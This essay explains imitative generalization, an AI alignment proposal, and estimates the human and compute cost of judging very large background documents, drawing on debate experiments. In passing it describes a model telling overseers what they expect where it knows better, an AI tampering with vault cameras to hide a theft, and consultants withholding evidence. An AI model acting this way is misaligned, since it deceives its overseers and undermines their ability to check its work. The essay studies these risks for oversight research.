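# The cost of human evaluation of very large background hypotheses in imitative generalization

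## What imitative generalization asks people to judge

Imitative generalization is a proposed method for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions whose answers people cannot check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it in July 2020 as "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who had worked on it with Christiano, renamed it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The method searches for a document of background claims that people find believable and that helps them predict answers already on record. People then use the document to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers. The method relies on human judgment at almost every stage, and the document may need to contain everything a strong model knows, which is far more than anyone could read.

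The worry behind imitative generalization is that a model with much more knowledge than its overseers can suggest a plan that looks good to them but has bad consequences that only the model can predict. Developers can train the model to answer questions about the plan, but only on questions where people can recognise a good answer. This training rewards the model equally for reporting its own knowledge and for giving the answer a person would have given. On the remaining questions, the model might do either, and Barnes warned that it might give the person's answer even where its own knowledge shows that answer to be wrong.

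### Two sets of questions

Let D be a set of questions x whose answers y people already know, and D* a differently distributed set whose answers they want. For example, D might contain several years of old forecasts and their outcomes, and D* might contain questions about the coming years that a planner's decisions depend on. The usual approach trains a neural network on D and runs it on D*, with no human evaluation. This network is called the direct predictor, and it is the baseline that any safer method has to match.

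It is hard to predict how a network trained on D will generalize to different kinds of questions. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed three language models towards one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured the effect on the other traits. Fine-tuning for cooperation also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of such side effects of fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. The parallel with D and D* is loose, because these are changes in behaviour rather than wrong answers to factual questions. Still, they are recent evidence that good performance in training leaves much uncertain about how a model will behave elsewhere.

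Christiano's remedy depends on the idea of a prior, meaning how strongly someone believes a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A neural network has something like a prior, because its architecture and training procedure make some ways of fitting D easier to reach than others. When two rules fit D equally well, this built-in preference determines which one the network learns, and there is little reason to think a sensible person would choose the same one. Barnes described one bad case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which a network that reasons about how to score well in training could beat an honest model of the world because it would reproduce even the mistakes in the training data. Another exposition of the method, *notes on learning the prior*, adds that answers that look right to the overseers may be easier to learn to give than accurate ones, because giving them requires only information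 the overseers can check. The aim is to let human beliefs about what is reasonable determine the step from D to D*, and to use neural networks only on questions like the ones they trained on.

### From one forecaster to a background document

Christiano built the method up from a case that needs no machine learning. If D and D* are both small, one person can study D, learn from it, and predict every answer in D*.

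Now let D* grow while D stays small. People forecast the answers to a random sample of D*, and a model trained on their forecasts answers the rest. A model that trains on a sample of human judgments and then replaces the people is called a learned imitation. Replacing people is fairly safe here because the sampled and remaining questions come from the same pool (they are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), and anyone who doubts an answer can ask a person the same question. This ensures good quality only on average. A model that gave one disastrous answer in a million could still get through training unnoticed.

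The hard case is when D also grows, say to billions of examples, and nobody can study it. Christiano proposed a background document, Z, containing claims, models and estimates that people take as given when they predict. It could include a few explicit ways of extrapolating trends, some assumptions about how the world works and guesses at a wide range of quantities. A computer goes through D to find the document that best helps people predict the examples in it. People only have to answer one question at a time, using Z.

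### The objective

What counts as the best document follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. In the derivation that *notes on learning the prior* gives, a person who could absorb all of D would end up believing a document Z with probability

P(Z | D) = P(D | Z) × Prior(Z) / P(D).

The denominator is the same for every document, so a search for the most probable Z can ignore it. One assumption simplifies the rest. Once the person has accepted Z, learning the answer to one question in D should not change the prediction for any other, because whatever the questions have in common is already in Z. P(D | Z) then breaks up into a product with one factor per question, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The best document, Z*, is the one that maximizes

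log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every question and answer in D.

Prior(Z), the plausibility score, is how likely a person finds the document before seeing D. It is usually given as a log probability in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A difference of 1 nat is a probability ratio of about 2.7. Since probabilities are at most 1, the scores are zero or negative, and a score nearer zero means a more believable document. The person has to keep D out of this judgment, or the same evidence would count twice.

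P(y | x, Z) is the conditional prediction, the probability a person gives to answer y for question x on the assumption that the document Z is true. The person has to work out what Z implies about x, even if they think Z is nonsense. If they give 90 percent to the correct answer, the question adds about −0.1 nats to the sum. At 50 percent it adds −0.7, and at 1 percent −4.6, so the sum falls sharply when a document makes people confident in wrong answers.

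Neither term is enough on its own. People could give a very high plausibility score to a document of bland truisms that didn't help answer any question in D. Barnes pointed out on AXRP that a document could also be an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. That document would fit D very well, but people would be trusting the direct predictor again, so they need to give it a low plausibility score.

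Sources disagree about what kind of thing Z is. Christiano wanted it to express uncertainty, so that it could give a disease's reproduction number as a range from 2 to 3 instead of a single value. The plausibility term then becomes a penalty for how far the document's distribution of beliefs departs from the person's own beliefs before seeing D. Barnes likewise told AXRP that the search should return a distribution, not a point estimate. *notes on learning the prior* instead treats Z* as the single most probable document, arguing that nothing more ambitious can be inferred from the concrete descriptions of the method. The choice makes little difference to the people judging Z, who still have to say how believable it is and what it implies about each question.

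### The steps of the method

Barnes turned the objective into a training procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. People look at candidate documents and judge how plausible each one is. They also look at questions from D and judge how plausible an answer is, assuming a given document.
2. Developers train one model to imitate the plausibility judgments and another to imitate the conditional predictions.
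3. A search program uses the two models to score documents by the objective, and looks for the Z with the highest total.
4. As the search moves on to new documents, people judge some of those as well, and the developers retrain both models on the fresh judgments.
5. When the search has settled on Z*, people use it to predict answers to a sample of questions from D*.
6. Developers train a final model on those predictions and run it on the rest of D*.

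The fourth step, collecting fresh human judgments, keeps the model from having to generalize to unfamiliar material, which the whole scheme is meant to avoid. A model that has learned only how people react to early, clumsy documents may badly mispredict their reactions to the polished ones that a search finds later.

People are also poor at assigning absolute probabilities to long documents. Barnes therefore suggested asking them which of two documents, or which of two answers, is more plausible, and fitting the models to these comparisons. Comparisons are enough for the search because it depends only on whether a change to Z makes it better or worse.

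The final model and the direct predictor both answer the questions in D*. The direct predictor learns from true answers in D and has to generalize to D*, whereas the final model learns from human predictions on D* itself. People therefore do the generalizing, using Z* to make their predictions.

Most of this machinery would be unnecessary if human time were unlimited. In the version Barnes sketched for AXRP, people would score the plausibility of every candidate document, then make a prediction for every item in D conditional on each candidate. A large D and a long search would require an enormous number of judgments, so models do most of the scoring.

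### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrated the method with dog breeds. In the example, the labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. They have a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky stands on snow. In the unlabelled set, D*, some huskies stand on grass. A direct predictor could learn that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or that it is any picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half. Both rules work on D, but the second fails on the huskies in D* that stand on grass.

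Under imitative generalization, Z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photos. Take two candidate documents that are identical except for their entry on huskies, with invented scores in nats:

| Entry on huskies | Fit to D | Plausibility score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" | −40 | −10 | −50 |
| "Many white pixels in the lower half" | −40 | −25 | −65 |

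Labellers would get a fit of −40 by assigning a probability of about 90 percent to the correct breed on each of 400 photos. The two documents fit the data equally well, but labellers find the first more plausible, because even someone who has never heard of huskies expects the name of a breed to depend on the dog and not on the ground beneath it. The documents' plausibility scores differ by 15 nats, a probability ratio of more than three million, so the search picks the first. Labellers then receive a photo of a husky on grass with instructions that mention fur and a wolfish look, and they have a good chance of labelling it correctly.

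More data could have had the same effect. Suppose D had included a few huskies on grass, and labellers had given "husky" 90 percent for each when using the first document but 1 percent when using the second. Each photo would favour the first document by 4.5 nats, so four would outweigh the whole difference in plausibility. Data could also favour the less plausible document. If the white-pixel document had fitted D at −20, its total would be −45 and it would win despite its low plausibility score. Plausibility scores matter most where D provides little evidence, and D provides the least evidence about the features that change between D and D*.

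*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier deliberately trained to make this kind of mistake. In its 20 training photos, the wolves stood on snow and the huskies did not. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The experimenters showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each image drove the prediction, only three still trusted it and 25 named the snow. The sample was small and the students were well prepared, but the result supports imitative generalization's assumption that people will reject a silly rule once they can see it. It also suggests that many will miss the rule if they see only its results. Shortcuts like this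 remain a problem. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a tool that captions a set of images, lists the objects and settings in the captions, and looks for those that a vision-language model spuriously associates with the target of a query.

Barnes acknowledged that the husky example makes the method look better than it should. Anyone who really had this problem would give the labellers a field guide, or let them browse D and take notes. Imitative generalization is useful only when the patterns in D are too numerous or intricate for people to learn that way. In those cases, Z is no longer a short list of instructions.

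### From a few pages to a library

Christiano first described Z as a few pages of background reading. A person can judge a few pages directly, but predictions based on them will be about as good as a well-briefed human's, and a direct predictor trained on billions of examples may do much better. To match that predictor, Christiano imagined Z as a full library, with books of facts and rules of thumb about the world. *Notes on learning the prior* compares this to letting someone spend a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. Their answers would go beyond what they could manage unaided, and the reasoning behind them would still be human.

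Nobody can read a very large background hypothesis before each judgment, so the proposal relies on two existing ideas for helping people with questions that are too big for them. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has people or models imitating them answer those, and combines the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, combined this with distillation, which means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slow process such as amplification. The distilled model then helps with the next round of harder questions. They also trained a "human predictor" to imitate the person who does the splitting and combining, which saves that person time.

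In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a person, who sees only the passages they cite. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) intended this partly for material too large to show a judge, since each debater can reveal a small part of it. The method depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. For a library-sized Z, the debaters would argue over what to predict about x if everything in Z were true, and the person would read a few paragraphs.

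On AXRP, Barnes used a physics problem to explain why Z would be useful even if debate works. One debater claims from experience that arguments from conservation of energy tend to give the right answer to such problems, and the other claims the same for arguments from forces. Neither has a proof; each is reporting a pattern across thousands of past cases. To decide between them, the judge would have to go through those cases, and do so again whenever a similar claim came up. Imitative generalization goes through the data once, in the search for Z, and debaters can then cite the relevant part of Z in later debates.

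Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and a few months later said on the AXRP podcast that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. Barnes put most emphasis on the difficulty of deciding what form Z should take, because a text containing all the information a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and it is unclear how text could convey what a model has learned about protein folding. In some proposals, a model produces parts of Z on request, so no one ever writes out the whole text. Others replace much of the text with an annotated neural network.

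Any version of imitative generalization has to deal with the competitiveness gap, which is the extra human time and computation a safer method needs, and the accuracy it loses, compared with the direct predictor. By Christiano's demanding standard, finding Z should be nearly as easy as fitting a network to D, and the resulting forecasts should be at least as good as the network's on questions like those in D.

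## Counting the cost against simply training a predictor

A direct predictor requires only the computing needed to train and run a network. Imitative generalization requires similar computing, since it also ends with a model that developers train and run, but it takes extra work before that stage. This extra work has four parts, which need to be counted separately because reducing one often increases another.

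| Line | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | People reading documents, scoring their plausibility and making predictions | Longer documents, more candidates, more questions |
| Computation for judging | Models that help people judge, or judge in their place | More judgments, and more work by models on each one |
| Computation for searching | Finding a good document, beyond what it takes to fit a network to D | More possible documents, and fewer clues about how to improve them |
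| Lost accuracy | Worse forecasts, because knowledge must pass through people | Patterns that people cannot describe or apply reliably |

Training a predictor directly requires none of these resources. If developers train models to imitate the labellers, they need fewer human hours but more computation. If they shorten the document, people can read it faster, but it probably leaves out something that would have improved the forecasts.

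Lost accuracy is the hardest cost to estimate. Barnes pointed out that it is probably much easier to teach someone a dog breed by showing examples than by describing it. Checking a photo for features that labellers can name may therefore be less accurate than fast, unconscious pattern recognition. A direct predictor avoids this problem on photos like those in D, but it may go wrong on D*, where imitative generalization could be more accurate.

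### The bill with no help from models

Suppose a search considers 1,000 candidate documents of 1,500 words each, and D contains 100,000 examples. Both numbers are modest for machine learning. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person could read each document in a little over six minutes and all 1,000 in about 105 hours, so scoring their plausibility would take a few weeks.

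The conditional predictions take far more time, because labellers must make one for every example in D with each of the 1,000 documents, or 100 million in all. At one minute each, that is about 830 working years of 2,000 hours. This assumes that a labeller reads a document once and then uses it for many predictions. If labellers had to reread the document before every prediction, the total would exceed 6,000 working years.

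A large company could hire 830 people for a year. But the number of predictions needed is the number of documents times the number of examples, so it grows very quickly. Christiano imagined a D with billions of examples, and a search over long texts could easily go through a million candidates. A million documents and a billion examples would need a million billion predictions, which would take more than eight billion working years, or about one for every person alive.

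Training a network avoids this multiplication. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how changing each of the network's parameters would affect the error on that batch, and adjusts them all at once. The whole run may need each example only a few times. Human predictions provide much less guidance, because they show how well a document did on a question but not which of its words to change.

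Labellers could save time by testing each document on a random sample of D, though how much they save depends on how close the documents are in performance. Suppose D has 100,000 examples and one document beats another by an average of 0.01 nats per example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats between examples. In a sample of 10,000, the expected lead is two standard errors, which is good enough for a rough choice and saves 90 percent of the work. In the husky example, however, a difference of 15 nats was decisive. That is only 0.00015 nats per example, and labellers would have to go through almost all of D to detect it. Sampling can therefore eliminate bad documents early in the search, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the good ones that remain.

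Reading takes up little of the total time in this small case, but most of it when documents are long enough. If a labeller spends 500 minutes making predictions from one document, reading it takes another 500 minutes once it reaches 120,000 words, the length of a long novel. Christiano's illustration of a very large Z was a text trillions of words long. Reading one trillion words once, at 240 words a minute, would take about 35,000 working years. According to Brysbaert, most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of roughly 28,000 to 48,000 years. Brysbaert also cites an earlier review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, the reading would take more than 8,000 years.

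Dividing the text among many readers would get it read sooner, but the total reading time would stay the same and nobody would have read the whole document. That time would also cover only one reading of one candidate hypothesis.

### How small the gap has to be

Developers may never use a method, however safe, if it costs much more than the direct predictor. According to the June 2026 essay *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, the usual objection to safety measures that need a lot of computation is that labs that skip them undercut labs that pay for them. Christiano therefore wanted a safe method to be competitive, not just possible in principle.

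Christiano's first test requires the search to be nearly as easy as fitting a network to D, and a method can fail it in several ways. Finding a good Z might be harder than finding good network weights. Training a model to predict what people would answer given a document might be harder than training one to predict the answers directly. Developers also have to do both jobs together, so progress on one keeps changing the other. Christiano thought the second difficulty might be manageable, because the model only has to be right about documents close to the one the search has reached.

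The other test is to match the direct predictor's accuracy on questions like those in D. A few pages of background reading would not be enough to pass it. As Christiano noted, people given those pages would not even match someone who had spent years practising on D. The test excludes D* because there is no record of the direct predictor's accuracy there.

These tests cover searching and accuracy, but neither limits the hours of human work. Christiano later said he was setting that problem aside and would first try to make the method work for a person with plenty of time to study Z in detail, even if Z were as large as the network's weights. He expected that extending the method to people with limited time would be straightforward. If that is wrong, a method could pass both of his tests and still require more human time than is available.

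Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set a similar standard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They asked how to train a model that predicts the future to report what it knows about events that people cannot see. In their running example, an AI guarding a diamond in a vault might find a plan that ends with the diamond gone and the cameras still showing it in place. They compared every proposed solution with an "unaligned benchmark", the same kind of predictor trained with no attempt to make it honest. The honest version should need a similar amount of computation to train, run in a similar time and make predictions that are about as good. Elsewhere they asked that training need only a small amount of extra computation, ideally growing sublinearly, or more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

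To see what sublinear growth would achieve, suppose the benchmark takes 1,000 units of computation to train and honesty adds 100, or 10 percent. Developers then move to a benchmark that takes 100 times as much computation.

- If the extra cost grows in proportion, it stays at 10 percent.
- If it grows with the square root of the benchmark's cost, it rises only tenfold and falls to 1 percent of the total for the benchmark.
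- If it grows with the benchmark's cost to the power of 1.5, it rises a thousandfold and doubles the bill.

A method that seems practical for today's models could therefore become impractical for later ones, or the reverse. The human labor required by the naive method becomes a bigger problem as models grow. If a larger model came with ten times as many examples and required searching ten times as many documents, the number of predictions would increase a hundredfold.

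ARC's report discusses human time mainly in connection with mistakes in the training labels. Christiano and colleagues considered a case where developers need a billion labels without a single error. They thought this might be achievable with enough care, but that taking extreme care over every label could raise costs unacceptably. Even at one minute each, a billion labels would take more than 8,000 working years. They suggested using software to identify the few labels that most affect the trained model, so that people could check those more carefully or discard them.

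### Whether gradient descent is cheaper than science

ARC's researchers worked by playing a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a plausible situation where it would fail. One strategy was to have AI assistants speed up human science until people understood everything the predictor did. "Science" here covers every way people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. The objection was that gradient descent may be more efficient than science.

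The argument is that gradient descent produced the predictor's knowledge by keeping whatever explained the training data well, while human knowledge grows through changes that people understand. There is no particular reason why such different processes should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Training an assistant that can teach people everything the predictor knows could take far more computation than training the predictor itself. A developer on a fixed budget would then have to stop early, leaving people with less understanding than the predictor has. If the AI guarding the vault later tampered with the cameras in a way that depended on the missing knowledge, its overseers would not find out.

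Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They asked readers to compare the cost of training a more powerful future version with the cost of training a model that could also break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They thought it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more. In the extreme case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on biological data, even if nobody knew much about the networks except that they predicted well.

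The argument needs only a plausible case of failure, because ARC was looking for a method that would work however the predictor turned out. Christiano and colleagues allowed that either process could take fewer resources for a given kind of knowledge, and that someone might yet show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. The argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that human understanding will keep up with the predictor using an acceptable amount of resources, but it gives no estimate of how much the two processes differ in the resources they need.

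Imitative generalization was meant to answer this objection by having a computer, rather than human scientists, discover the knowledge. The computer would search through possible changes to people's picture of the world, using only as much computation as training the benchmark predictor. People would only have to use the knowledge the search found.

There is some reason to hope that using knowledge is much cheaper than discovering it. Christiano and colleagues imagined aliens handing us the program that runs our universe, along with enough computing power to run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules. With the program in hand, people could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to familiar things, and the authors guessed that this might take only a few years. But they did not know how people would recognise the right correspondence,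 and they did not expect developers to have time for such a study in practice. (They also worried that the best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to an idea like "diamond".)

Even a few years of study would take many human hours. The search also requires computation to judge proposed changes, since Christiano and colleagues expected a change to be too large for a person to understand without AI help. The search itself may also take more resources than it appears to. In an appendix, they considered having people play a training game as well as they could, using rules of thumb found by imitative generalization. They thought people might do significantly better than ordinary gradient descent, because human beliefs about what is reasonable should help. But people would need those rules in a form they could use, which "may be more expensive than directly integrating them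 into an agent". They thought this issue was much like the general question of whether imitative generalization is competitive.

That question is still open. If finding Z in a form that people can use took ten times as much compute, the method would fail to meet ARC's standard even if the labellers worked for free. The extra compute could disappear if human beliefs narrowed the search enough.

### Debate without a document

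Developers who have already decided that people must be able to check the answers need to know instead whether Z is worth the effort, or whether amplification or debate could work well enough with D alone.

One reader asked Barnes why people and their AI helpers could not simply browse D as needed. Barnes replied that this leaves three options when an answer depends on patterns in a large dataset. They can go through the dataset for every such question, which is very slow; refuse to trust the model's answer, which makes the model less useful; or hope that the answer is correct, which is unsafe. The reader also asked whether Z only made the process more efficient or allowed it to solve problems that were otherwise out of reach. Barnes thought Z made new problems solvable, at least with any reasonable amount of computation.

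The reason is that debaters can challenge any claim, which opens a branch about whatever supports it. For a claim like the one about energy conservation, that support is a pattern across thousands of past cases. Barnes argued that debate without Z could answer everything that debate with Z could only if it allowed branches as large as the whole training set at arbitrary points in the argument.

The judge would not have to read such a branch in full. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many of the 100,000 examples in D fit the pattern. Each gives a count for each half of the examples. The judge picks a half on which they disagree, and the debaters divide it again. After 17 rounds they are down to a single example, which the judge can check. But an honest debater has to go through all 100,000 examples to be sure its counts are correct, and has to do so again for the next claim. Judging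 therefore takes mainly computation rather than human hours.

One way to compare the two methods is to count the examples or passages that a person or model has to inspect. Without Z, each claim about a pattern takes 100,000 inspections. With Z, searching through 1,000 candidate documents takes 100 million inspections at the start. After that, each claim takes ten inspections, assuming it requires looking up ten passages of Z.

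| Claims about patterns in D | Inspections without Z | Inspections with Z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 1 million | 100 billion | 110 million |

Z starts to save work overall when the number of claims exceeds the number of documents the search had to score. A planner with 10,000 forecasts to make, each resting on 20 such claims, would have 200,000 claims. Z would then save a lot of work if the search scored 1,000 documents, but none if it scored a million.

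Debate would sometimes take less work than these figures indicate. Debaters could estimate how often energy arguments succeed, to within about five percentage points, by checking a random sample of 400 cases. Barnes's argument is strongest for patterns that sampling would miss because they are rare or so faint that they show up only in the whole dataset. Z also has to contain the pattern. If the search left it out, the debaters have to go back to D.

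In the discussion of Christiano's original proposal, another reader asked what Z adds if amplification can already handle a huge text, since it could then work on D directly. The reader answered that using Z is clearly better if Z is much smaller than D, because D then has to be condensed only once. Christiano thought it reasonable to expect Z to be that small. Z only has to compete with a network's weights, which are already a condensed version of D, so he expected Z to be about the same size as the weights.

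Debate and imitative generalization can also overlap. Christiano and colleagues mentioned a form of debate in which the debaters propose whole models of the world and the developers score those models on the training set. A single move could be about as large as the debater's own network. This kind of debate would require much the same search as imitative generalization.

So Barnes's reply is valid for large numbers of questions that depend on patterns spread throughout D, but it does not address the direct predictor, which needs neither a search for Z nor a debate. The same reader suggested that amplification could be run on D* without Z and might still do better than people. Christiano answered that this would not be enough, because the safe method has to perform as well as an ordinary machine-learning system, which learns from D, and so it has to learn from D too.

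### What developers might pay

The acceptable gap depends on how much developers are willing to give up for oversight, and they seldom state a figure publicly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) comes fairly close, though it deals with a simpler kind of oversight, in which one model reads the reasoning another writes before answering. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training computation varied by a factor of about 100, and compared them on mathematics, science and coding problems. Developers could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor and its answers were only slightly worse, but it used more computation to answer.

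OpenAI called this extra computation and small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It said that accepting the tax might become necessary as models improve and people use them where more is at stake, but it did not commit to doing so. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its comparison ignored how much longer users would have to wait. Still, the work shows that a leading developer considers the tradeoff reasonable for the sake of oversight. It does not suggest that OpenAI would pay for hundreds of years of human labour.

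Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the question as a budgeting problem. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, often assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. A measure might, for example, reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20 percent would. The assumption fits a company that takes the risks seriously but is racing competitors, or one whose safety-minded staff can bargain for changes up to some total loss of usefulness. Either company would choose the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost, so it would have to weigh imitative generalization against simple monitoring within the same budget.

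The assumption fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. According to Redwood Research, a company under that pressure may choose whatever satisfies its critics, and how easy a measure is to explain and verify can matter more than how cheap it is. This would not obviously favour a method built around a document that nobody can read in full.

Time may be as scarce as money. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out scenarios with less and less political will behind safety work:

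- Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B assumes that the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C has a leading company spend a lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company with limited computation.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a plan much like Greenblatt's third scenario. In this plan, the developer is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors, has limited resources for safety, and leans towards continuing despite a large risk. These are planning assumptions by people outside the companies, and real developers might do better or worse.

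Under these assumptions, a company would need about 1,700 full-time labellers to fit the naive approach's 830 working years of labelling into six months, which is expensive but possible. Reading a trillion-word document once in the same six months would take 70,000 people, or 3,500 people over ten years.

Developers could also reserve expensive oversight for the few decisions that might lead to catastrophe. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes this to address the worry about being undercut. If a safety measure makes an action 100 times as expensive, but only one action in a thousand needs it, the whole system costs about 10 percent more. Companies already do something similar when they give a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account and make everyone else submit requests.

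Checking only a fraction of the questions suits debate without Z better than imitative generalization. Debate without Z requires human work for each question checked, so a developer who checks a thousandth of the questions needs about a thousandth of the work. With imitative generalization, the developer has to complete the search for Z before using it on a single new question. In the example with a million claims about patterns in D, Z reduced the number of inspections by a factor of about 900. If only a thousandth of those claims need checking, debate without Z takes 1,000 inspections, about as many as imitative generalization.

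## Predicting from a document too long to read

The search for Z needs two judgments, and the conditional prediction is the easier one to make when nobody can read the whole document. *notes on learning the prior* gives the example of someone labelling a photo of a dog, who needs only the entries on dogs that look like it. Similarly, someone looking something up on Wikipedia opens only a few of its millions of articles. If a prediction depends on only a few passages, most of Z can stay unread, provided the right passages are found.

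In debate, models find the relevant passages of Z for the labeller. For example, the labeller might have a photo of a husky on grass and a Z that covers every breed of dog. One model argues for "husky" and quotes a passage on thick fur and wolfish faces. The other argues for "malamute" and quotes a passage on malamutes, which look similar but are heavier. The first replies with a passage on eye colour. After a few rounds, the labeller gives a probability for each answer. Developers train both models to win, so if one quotes misleadingly, the other gains by quoting what it left out.

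### What one judgment costs

Suppose the models show the judge 2,000 words for each question. At 238 words a minute, the judge reads for a little over eight minutes per question, however long Z is. Judging 100,000 questions then takes about 14,000 hours, or seven working years, which is enough to cover every example in D for one candidate document. Reading a trillion-word document once would take 35,000 working years.

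Judging a transcript takes longer than reading it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,476 human judgments that took over a thousand hours in total. That is more than nine minutes per judgment, although each transcript had at most 900 words and could be read in less than four minutes. Some judges also questioned the models, which added to the time. If judging time rose in proportion to length, 100,000 judgments of 2,000-word transcripts would take about 34,000 hours.

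Debate also doesn't reduce the number of judgments. At eight minutes each, the 100 million predictions in the earlier example would take about 7,000 working years, compared with 830 for labellers who have already read a short document. Debate therefore saves time only when Z is too long to read and remember, and a search would still need models to imitate most of the judging. The debaters also need computation to find relevant passages for every question.

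### Judges who see only quotations

The closest tests of this idea use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters read a science fiction story, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations, which software checks against the text. Because the stories are invented, judges can rarely answer from general knowledge. Their task is much like predicting from Z, since they have to work out what a text implies whether or not it is true.

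The first attempts, one-turn and two-turn debates between people held in 2022, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recall in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had better results with longer debates and skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge decided when to stop. For comparison, they used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

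When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the experts did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Khan and colleagues got much better results from models a few months later, mainly with GPT-4 Turbo. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.

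| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge has no text | Judge has full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | 84% | 74% | 50% (chance) | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Model debaters, human judges (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Model debaters, model judges (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

Consultancy did worse largely because a lone expert can withhold evidence. In 52 percent of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. More persuasive consultants made Khan and colleagues' model judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo, so judges might now do better than those in the table. But Khan and colleagues stressed that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence.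 Without the quotation check, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

These percentages make debate look better than it is as a way to use Z, because the search for Z adds up log probabilities instead of counting right answers. Michael and colleagues scored their judges in almost the same way. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who said 50 percent at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, but they averaged below −1 in consultancies and in debates with GPT-4, which is worse than if they had answered 50 percent without listening.

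Without the deductions, the average for human debates is about −0.76 bits, or −0.5 nats. A judge who was right 84 percent of the time and always reported 84 percent confidence would have averaged −0.63 bits. Overconfidence accounts for part of the difference, since judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. The penalties for such mistakes are large enough to affect which document is chosen. If independent errors in judging moved each score by 0.5 nats, the total over 100,000 questions would vary by about 160 nats. In the husky example, a difference of 15 nats decided between the two documents. Reducing the variation to that level by repeated judging would take more than 100 judgments per question.

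The experiments also used short texts. The stories were about 5,000 words long and the debates about 1,000, so judges had about 80 percent less to read. With a trillion-word Z, 2,000 words would be one part in 500 million. Michael and colleagues thought it promising that debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of a story on average, since this suggests that judges can reach a decision without understanding most of the source. Both teams left open whether judges could still do so if the evidence were scattered through a library.

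### Other tasks and later experiments

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Three of the tasks involved an article hidden from the judge. On those, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the article, except for the weakest judge, which did no better with debate than when answering alone. But every judge did best when it could read the article. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. This suggests that debate's main benefit in these experiments was to deliver information the judge lacked, which is also its purpose with Z. The results also suggest that judges lose some accuracy when they rely on debate instead of reading the text.

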